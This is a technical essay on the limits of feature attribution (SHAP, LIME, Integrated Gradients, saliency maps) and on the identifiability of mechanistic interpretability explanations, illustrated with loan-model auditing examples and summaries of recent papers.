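Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on them. The procedure starts with none of the applicant's features known. It reveals them one at a time in some order and records how much the output changes as each one appears. It then repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes:

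φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

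Defining *v*(*S*) is difficult because a loan model has no output for an applicant whose income is unknown. The user can fill in the missing features from one fixed baseline, average the model's output over values from a background data set, or average only over people who match the applicant on the known features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores has three attractive properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features get nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes in a way that increases its contribution. The set is unique only once someone has chosen *v*. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging over people who match on the known features, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which means averaging over the background data regardless of what is known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive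 Feature Attribution* that the two versions give different Shapley values when features depend on one another.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and does not use postcode. Half the applicants have high incomes, and they are exactly the people who live in postcode A. For a high-income applicant, a method that fills in unknown features by averaging over all applicants gives income an importance score of 0.5 and postcode a score of 0. A method that averages only over applicants who match the known features gives each a score of 0.25, because learning either one raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and they share the increase equally. The first method shows which features the model uses, but it relies on outputs for people who don't exist, such as high earners outside postcode A. The second keeps to real applicants but gives credit to a feature the model doesn't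 use. An auditor checking whether the model uses postcode would want the first.

The choice of background matters even for a linear model with independent features, where φⱼ = *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − average of *x*ⱼ). Suppose each extra £1,000 of income lowers the risk score by 0.005. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the attribution to income is +0.025 against a background that averages £35,000, and −0.025 against one that averages £25,000. Income counts against her in the first chart and in her favour in the second, though the model and the applicant are the same. A bank that picks the background after seeing the charts therefore has a lot of freedom over which explanation it reports.

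### Two functions with the same scores

A small example shows what the scores leave out. Let *x*₁ = 1 mean that an applicant has a guarantor and *x*₂ = 1 that she has a permanent job. The output is the share of a £10,000 credit limit that she receives. One bank uses *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, which grants the limit only if she has both. Another uses *g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, which grants half the limit for each. An applicant with both gets the full £10,000 from either bank.

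The baseline is (0, 0). Under *f*, the guarantor adds *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0) = 0 if it comes first and *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5. By symmetry, the job also gets 0.5. Under *g*, each feature adds 0.5 in either order.

| | *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ | *g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
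| Gradient at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Output at (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

If the applicant loses her job, the first bank gives her nothing and the second gives her £5,000. The Shapley values are identical, so she can't use them to learn which will happen. Integrated Gradients doesn't distinguish the banks either, since the slope of *f* along the line from (0, 0) is α and its integral is also 0.5.

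Whether LIME separates the two banks can depend on the width of its neighbourhood, σ. Suppose it uses all four combinations of the features as its copies and fits a line with an intercept. Both coefficients for *g* are then 0.5 at any width. Both coefficients for *f* are 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 0.98 when σ is 0.5 and 0.53 when σ is 3, so the difference between the banks is clear in a narrow neighbourhood and nearly disappears in a wide one.

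The gradient does distinguish *f* from *g*, and here it also gives the right answer for losing the job. But *h* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 has the same output and gradient as *f* at (1, 1), although at (0, 0) *f* is 0 and *h* is −1. No list of scores can distinguish all functions from one another. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations, each of which could have its own output, while twenty scores and a baseline are only 21 numbers.

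### The impossibility theorem

It would matter less if such pairs were rare curiosities. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that they are everywhere once the models are moderately flexible. Their theorem concerns a user who wants to tell apart two ways a model might behave near an input, for instance whether the risk score rises or falls as income increases. It has three conditions:

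- The method's scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline data. In addition, when a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues call these properties completeness and linearity. (Completeness here is only about adding up, not about how much of a model an explanation covers.) SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.
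- Some of the baseline values for the feature lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with suitable two-piece linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose the user applies any rule at all to the scores to decide between the two behaviours. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case rate of correct answers for models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same rate for models with the second. The theorem's conclusion is that

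specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss, which ignores the model, already achieves 1.

The proof works by keeping a model fixed near the input and changing it elsewhere until the scores take the required values. With one feature and a single baseline point, the only score must equal *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Suppose two models both predict a risk of 0.24 at an income of £30,000 and 0.40 at a baseline of zero income. Income scores −0.16 in both. Above £30,000, the predicted risk may keep falling in one model and start to rise in the other, so a negative score for income doesn't imply that earning more would lower the predicted risk.

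A feature can also score zero and still affect the decision. Suppose a baseline applicant has a risk of 0.20. Giving her the postcode of the applicant under review raises it to 0.28, giving her that applicant's income instead raises it to 0.22, and giving her both lowers it to 0.14. Postcode adds 0.08 when it comes first and subtracts 0.08 when it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Yet if the applicant under review moved to the baseline postcode, her risk would rise from 0.14 to 0.22, and a bank with a threshold of 0.20 would refuse her.

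The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. To study this, Bilodeau and colleagues first took a family of simple one-feature polynomials, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that for suitable baselines the score and the slope differ in sign in between a quarter and a half of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For twenty test inputs per data set, they varied features by up to 10% of their range to see how each network actually behaved. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which features mattered and in which direction to change a feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes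 did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, but they don't guarantee anything about how the model responds to changes. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem also doesn't rule out attribution in every case. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient reliably separates features that matter from features that don't. Methods such as LIME fall outside the theorem's conditions, which means only that this proof doesn't apply to them.

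The theorem also does not apply to direct queries, because anyone who can run the model can change the input and see how the output changes. Testing one proposed change for one applicant takes a single query. For a broader test, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steep the function is, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features the auditor varies together.

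### What the recipient has to know about the model

Whether importance scores are informative also depends on what their recipient already knows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) bases a definition for tabular data on this idea. Suppose an applicant knows that the bank's model belongs to some class, such as decision trees with at most five levels of questions. The model's output for her rules out every model in the class that would have given her a different output, and the explanation may rule out more. Under the paper's definition, the explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other applicants, there is some chance that the remaining models allow fewer combinations of outputs on that sample than were possible before she received the explanation.

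| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | Slopes are limited and can't change faster than a fixed rate |
| SHAP, with background averages | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is below a fixed limit |
| Anchor (a rule under which the output mostly stays the same) | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
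| Counterfactual (a changed input with a different outcome) | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or no closer input has a different outcome |

The proofs resemble the one for the impossibility theorem. A differentiable function can have any slope at the applicant's position and still match any finite list of outputs for other people, because it can change direction in the small gap between the applicant and the others. SHAP values depend on a larger region, but only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant and on the overall average. A deep enough tree can satisfy those constraints and still match the outputs for everyone else. Günther and colleagues also proved that any finite number of explanations does no better than one, so a bank could not solve the problem by publishing charts for 10,000 applicants.

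This is a strict standard because it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, so a recipient might still learn something from the same scores about what is likely, a case Günther and colleagues leave to later research. The positive results are also weaker than they look, because the proof for trees of depth *K* relies on samples of about 2ᴷ people, which is over a million for a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a helpful explanation.

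An auditor can still act on the result by asking for facts about the model along with the scores. Suppose the slope for income is −0.012 per thousand pounds, and the bank can prove that this slope changes by at most 0.0005 for each further thousand. For a rise of £4,000, the slope alone gives a predicted fall of 0.048, with an error of at most ½ × 0.0005 × 4² = 0.004. An applicant at 0.24 would end up between 0.188 and 0.196, under the threshold of 0.20. Without the limit on how fast the slope changes, the auditor couldn't guarantee anything about a rise of £4,000 from the slope. Tree depth is easy to report, but a useful limit on the slope's change is usually much harder to establish for a large network.

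### Methods that disagree

Feature attribution methods define importance differently, so they often rank features differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

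Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets. The methods disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had twenty features, than on the COMPAS rearrest data, which had seven. Part of this gap arises because two lists of the top five out of seven features must share at least three. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

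In a further study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient-times-input, a simpler relative of Integrated Gradients, in 7%. Participants commonly chose a method because it had better theory, was more recent, or produced output that matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor reason, because it favours whichever explanation is more plausible. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of participants who had met disagreements in their own work either followed a personal rule of thumb or had no way to settle them, but this is only 12 of 14 people.

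Later work has mostly confirmed that the methods disagree, but has interpreted the disagreement differently. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes no sense, because they measure different things. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, the gradient of 1 and the Shapley value of 0.5 are both right. They propose that anyone who publishes scores should also report the choices behind them, such as the baseline and the neighbourhood. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods replace missing features and divide up interactions, and it looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. Different settings of a single method can also produce disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning against trusting any single explanation, and notes that methods which agree can all be wrong. Shapley values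 and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on *f* and *g*, but neither shows what happens when the applicant loses her job.

Retraining a model can also change the scores without changing the predictions. Across 20 data sets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they shared none. On census data, sex could be among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model, so a fairness audit would flag only the first. Both explanations may be accurate, since the two models can compute their answers differently.

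The problem is worst for features that nearly duplicate each other, such as annual and monthly income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. When two of them play equal roles, retraining the model reverses their order about half the time, and averaging only over matching people doesn't help. A notice may therefore list annual income above monthly income only because of chance in one training run.

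### Pictures that survive random weights

For images, attribution scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed that the appearance of these maps can be badly misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that there was no real relationship between pictures and labels for a map to show, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels.

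Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same maps from random weights as from trained ones, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the input (minus the baseline), so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are.

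The main finding has held up, with qualifications. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified produces different maps when the model's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so this version gave no reason to prefer either. Researchers still use the original test, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did to check a new image classifier. Failing the test is good evidence that a map contains little information about the trained model, but passing requires little, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

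### Cues that nobody was looking for

Attribution is often used to catch a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training pictures of a single class, they planted one of three cues: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other pictures changed the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For normal models, this rate had to be below 10%.

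The attribution methods could find a visible tag, but they also highlighted it when the model did not use it. The table gives the average similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag (1 means identical).

| Pictures and method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
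| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model did not use the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of model on pictures without the cue, to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. For plain gradients on hand X-rays, the maps had a similarity of only 0.37, so they differed. But a user normally has no clean model for comparison, and a map of a picture without the tag can't highlight the tag.

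Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Without an explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a cue was 4. With SmoothGrad maps or either of two other kinds of explanation, the median was 3, more cautious but not a rejection. When participants knew about possible cues in advance, the median fell to 2 only for those who used TCAV, a method that tests whether a model depends on a concept the user names.

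*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to evaluate explanations in the same situation and concluded, more hopefully, that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. The results from Adebayo and colleagues cover image classifiers and a limited set of methods, so they don't settle the matter for loan data or text. If an auditor suspects a cue that people can see, the results support computing the scores on inputs that contain it, for the class it is supposed to favour. Given the false alarms, the auditor should then add the cue to other inputs and check whether the answers change, which is how the experimenters established whether a model relied on the cue.

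### Questions that attribution can answer

Attribution works well for finding things to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Counts from the training data confirmed the fault, as "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Günther and colleagues likewise accept attribution for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional false lead does little harm.

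Shapley values also exactly divide the difference between this applicant's score and a stated comparison among her features, with interactions shared according to Shapley's rule. A bank can truthfully report the result as long as it states the comparison and how it filled in missing features. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, Shapley values based on background averages give each feature's actual contribution relative to its average contribution. Even then, they give each function's value at only one point, so they don't show how another £1,000 of income would change her score unless the income function is a straight line.

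To find out whether an applicant would have got the loan with £4,000 more income, an auditor should query the model with the higher income, though importance scores may suggest which changes to try. If the bank claims that the model does not use postcode, a non-zero Shapley value for postcode based on background averages is evidence against the claim, because a feature that the function ignores always gets zero. Zeros for every applicant are weaker evidence for the claim, since positive and negative contributions can cancel. These scores can't test a claim that the network does not infer ethnicity from the other inputs, because only inputs get scores and ethnicity isn't one of them.

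## Identifiability: when incompatible explanations fit the same model

An auditor who wants to know whether a loan network infers ethnicity from other inputs needs an account of how the network computes its score, which researchers call a mechanistic explanation. Two conflicting explanations can both pass the standard tests, and then the tests give no reason to believe one over the other. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from the other admissible explanations.

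### An algorithm and its place in the network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", an algorithm much simpler than the network, and a "where", the neurons that carry it out and a rule for translating their activations into the algorithm's variables. In a network that scores loan applications, the what might be "estimate from the postcode whether the applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group, and raise the risk score if so". The where might be "neuron 40 holds the estimate, and an activation above 0.6 means yes". Two explanations conflict if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour or put the same algorithm in different places.

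Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its neurons. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for something that matches its variables.

### Removing parts and swapping values

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, disabling everything outside it and checking whether the outputs stay the same. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree, which equals one minus the fidelity used for surrogates.

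As with deleted pixels, the result of disabling a neuron depends on what replaces its activation, such as zero, its average, or its value on a different input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about Paris in particular.

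An interchange intervention tests the algorithm as well as the place. The researcher runs the network on a source input *s* and records the activations said to hold some variable. The researcher then runs it on a base input *b*, overwrites those activations with the recorded ones, and notes the output. The same swap in the algorithm gives a prediction to compare with that output. If neuron 40 really holds an estimate of ethnicity, giving one applicant the activation recorded from another should change the score as the algorithm predicts. With *n* possible inputs, interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two agree:

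IIA = (1/*n*²) Σ 1[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)].

The sum covers all *n*² pairs of base and source inputs. *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's output after the swap, *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. For large networks, researchers estimate the figure from a sample of pairs.

This test is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple algorithm counts as a correct high-level description of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the theory as a common language for mechanistic research, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to the model's internal workings.

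### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a network small enough to check by hand. Its input *X* is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy *X*, and the output *Y* is 1 if either node is 1, so *Y* always equals *X*. In a loan model, *X* could be 1 for applicants from a particular postcode, A and B could be two neurons that detect that postcode, and *Y* could be a penalty on the risk score.

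There are four possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty one. We test {A} by setting B to 0. The output is then A, which equals *X*, so the circuit error is zero. {B} has zero error for the same reason, and so does {A, B}, since testing it disables nothing. Three conflicting explanations therefore pass, and only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0 and is wrong with probability *p*.

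Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping the names of A and B doesn't change the network, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must rank the two circuits equally.

Forcing A and B to chosen values one at a time does distinguish between the explanations. In the table, a circuit that leaves out a node treats that node as 0, whatever value the researcher gives it.

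| Test | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0, nothing forced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *X* = 1, nothing forced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| *X* = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 1, A forced to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 1, B forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. These are interchange interventions, since forcing A to 1 gives it the value it would take on a source input of 1.

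Suppose a bank reported {A} as the mechanism behind the postcode penalty and switched off neuron A to remove it. B would still produce the penalty for applicants from that postcode. An auditor who switched off only A would see no change in any score and might wrongly conclude that the network ignored the postcode.

When some explanation is exactly right, adding questions to the test can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that answer all of them correctly. In a large network, it is hard to know which questions to add, because a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts.

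### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicting explanations in networks they had trained. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

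They also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm. Perfect scores on this test therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

Some of these conflicts are slight. In one circuit from a similar network, two first-layer neurons can be interpreted as computing "not both inputs" and "neither input". A second-layer neuron can be interpreted equally well as computing "either of these" or as copying "not both". These two interpretations differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which never happens in a normal run. Other conflicts matter more. Under one interpretation of the same circuit, the output reverses one second-layer neuron, A, and doesn't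 depend on the other, B. Under another, the output copies B and doesn't depend on A. Someone deciding which neuron to monitor would therefore choose A under the first interpretation and B under the second.

Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The interpretation counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

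They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which had at most three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because each of the late circuits can complete it.

### Explanations that fit untrained networks

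Interchange interventions become less informative the more freedom researchers have in translating activations into variables. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so a common method transforms a layer's activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, swaps some of the transformed numbers, and transforms the result back. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

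Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer can produce any output, given the right activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
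- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if a layer's activations still identify the input exactly, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's output from them and write back activations that make the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that is attributed to the network.

Their experiments dropped the theorem's last assumption. They used a standard task called indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were in the shop, and Ben gave the bag to" with "Anna". They tested untrained models from Pythia, a family of open language models. These models have random weights and can't do the task. With non-linear maps, a simple algorithm for the task fitted them with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

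Sutter and colleagues also report evidence that the problem is limited. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that did not appear in the sentences used to fit the map, so the map had partly memorised its examples. Linear maps fitted the algorithm well only after the model was trained, and their fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance. An auditor should therefore ask how flexible the map was and whether the test used new material. But restricting the map to be linear still assumes something about how the network stores information, and the test can't confirm that assumption.

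Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones the feature responded to. In many settings the scores for random and trained models were similar, much as some saliency maps change little when a network's weights are randomised. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which left features nothing consistent to respond to.

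Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

Even for a single trained model, the list of features depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. If a company reports that its model has no feature for ethnicity, another run might find one.

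### Explanations as statistical estimates

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 demonstration in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis, which reported brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has similar false discoveries and a deeper problem as well, and proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data. This requires the researcher to state three things:

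- The query set is the collection of questions that the explanation should answer, with a weight μ for each. A question might be "what is the output if A is forced to 1?"
- The admissible explanations are the forms an answer may take, such as circuits, short rules or linear probes.
- The error measure *D* is the penalty for a wrong answer.

The error of an explanation *e* is then its average penalty,

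*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*q*(*f*), *e*(*q*))],

where the average runs over questions *q* drawn according to μ, *q*(*f*) is the network's true answer and *e*(*q*) is the explanation's. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant in advance. In the two-pathway network, asking only about normal outputs gives three explanations with zero error. Adding questions about forced values leaves one. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the admissible answers as well as on the network.

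Existing measures fit this scheme. For instance, interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − *L* when the questions are all possible swaps, weighted equally, and *D* is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The scheme also separates four ways an explanation can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings | A different thousand applicants gives a different circuit |
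| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation fits badly | No rule with three conditions comes close to the network's scores |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | {A} and {B} both reproduce the postcode penalty |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about | A probe can read ethnicity from the activations, and the report says the network uses it |

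The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better statistics can reduce estimation error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes much of the instability of circuits to averaging noisy importance scores over a limited data set and then applying a cut-off, so that small fluctuations produce different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that an improved method produced more similar circuits across several samples of 1,000 sentences from the same source. It also recommends separate searches for differently worded templates, since these activate different circuits. But choosing between {A} and {B} requires new questions or a smaller set of admissible explanations, because no amount of extra data of the same kind would distinguish them.

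### Comparing a result with randomised networks

The proposal's most practical part is a significance test. A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to *B* null models, and gives each result a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of null models with *T* ≥ *T* of the real network) / (*B* + 1).

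Suppose a probe predicts ethnicity from a loan network's activations with 80% accuracy, and probes on 3 of 100 randomised networks reach at least 80%. Then *p* = 4/101, or about 0.04. With *B* randomised networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), so using 20 makes a value below 0.05 possible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks for each. The first two kinds read the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones at any layer. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers but did not reach significance. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, also beat guessing, but they did significantly better on the trained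 network than on the randomised ones only in the middle layers, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

The geography probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The randomised networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the figure was still about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved on the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. So the model builds up some knowledge of geography in its layers, but much of the information the probes used was already in the embeddings.

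Despite these results, the other layers may still contain the information. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can still detect the word "dreadful" in its activations. Similarly, a probe can probably predict ethnicity from a loan network that receives postcodes, whether or not the network learned to infer ethnicity during training. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network infers. Randomising all the weights provides one alternative. The paper also suggests randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using partly trained versions of the model, and each answers a different question.

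A significant result does not rule out two of the four failures. The network may not use what the probe found, and other explanations may fit equally well. In the two-pathway network, {A} has no error and would do better than nearly any randomised comparison, but it omits half the mechanism.

### Whether toy networks mislead

One objection to these findings is that a network with six hidden neurons has little in common with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the difference is large but answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale would have to show why. Later experiments on language models suggest that the problem persists, although they make some of the conflicts look less serious.

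Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They shared only 96, which is 4.1% of the connections that appear in either circuit and close to chance. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero, so both are good explanations by the usual standards.

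This shows that very different parts of GPT-2 can do the task, but not that both do it in normal operation. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit and kept everything else, including more than nine-tenths of the other circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than chance. The two circuits are therefore not independent backups like A and B. Checking whether a circuit can do the task with the rest of the model silenced may be too easy a test.

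Different circuits can also belong to the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of words, and varied only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and confirmed that they could distinguish the rules using the same tests. They conclude that structural differences alone don't establish that mechanisms differ. They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, could inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

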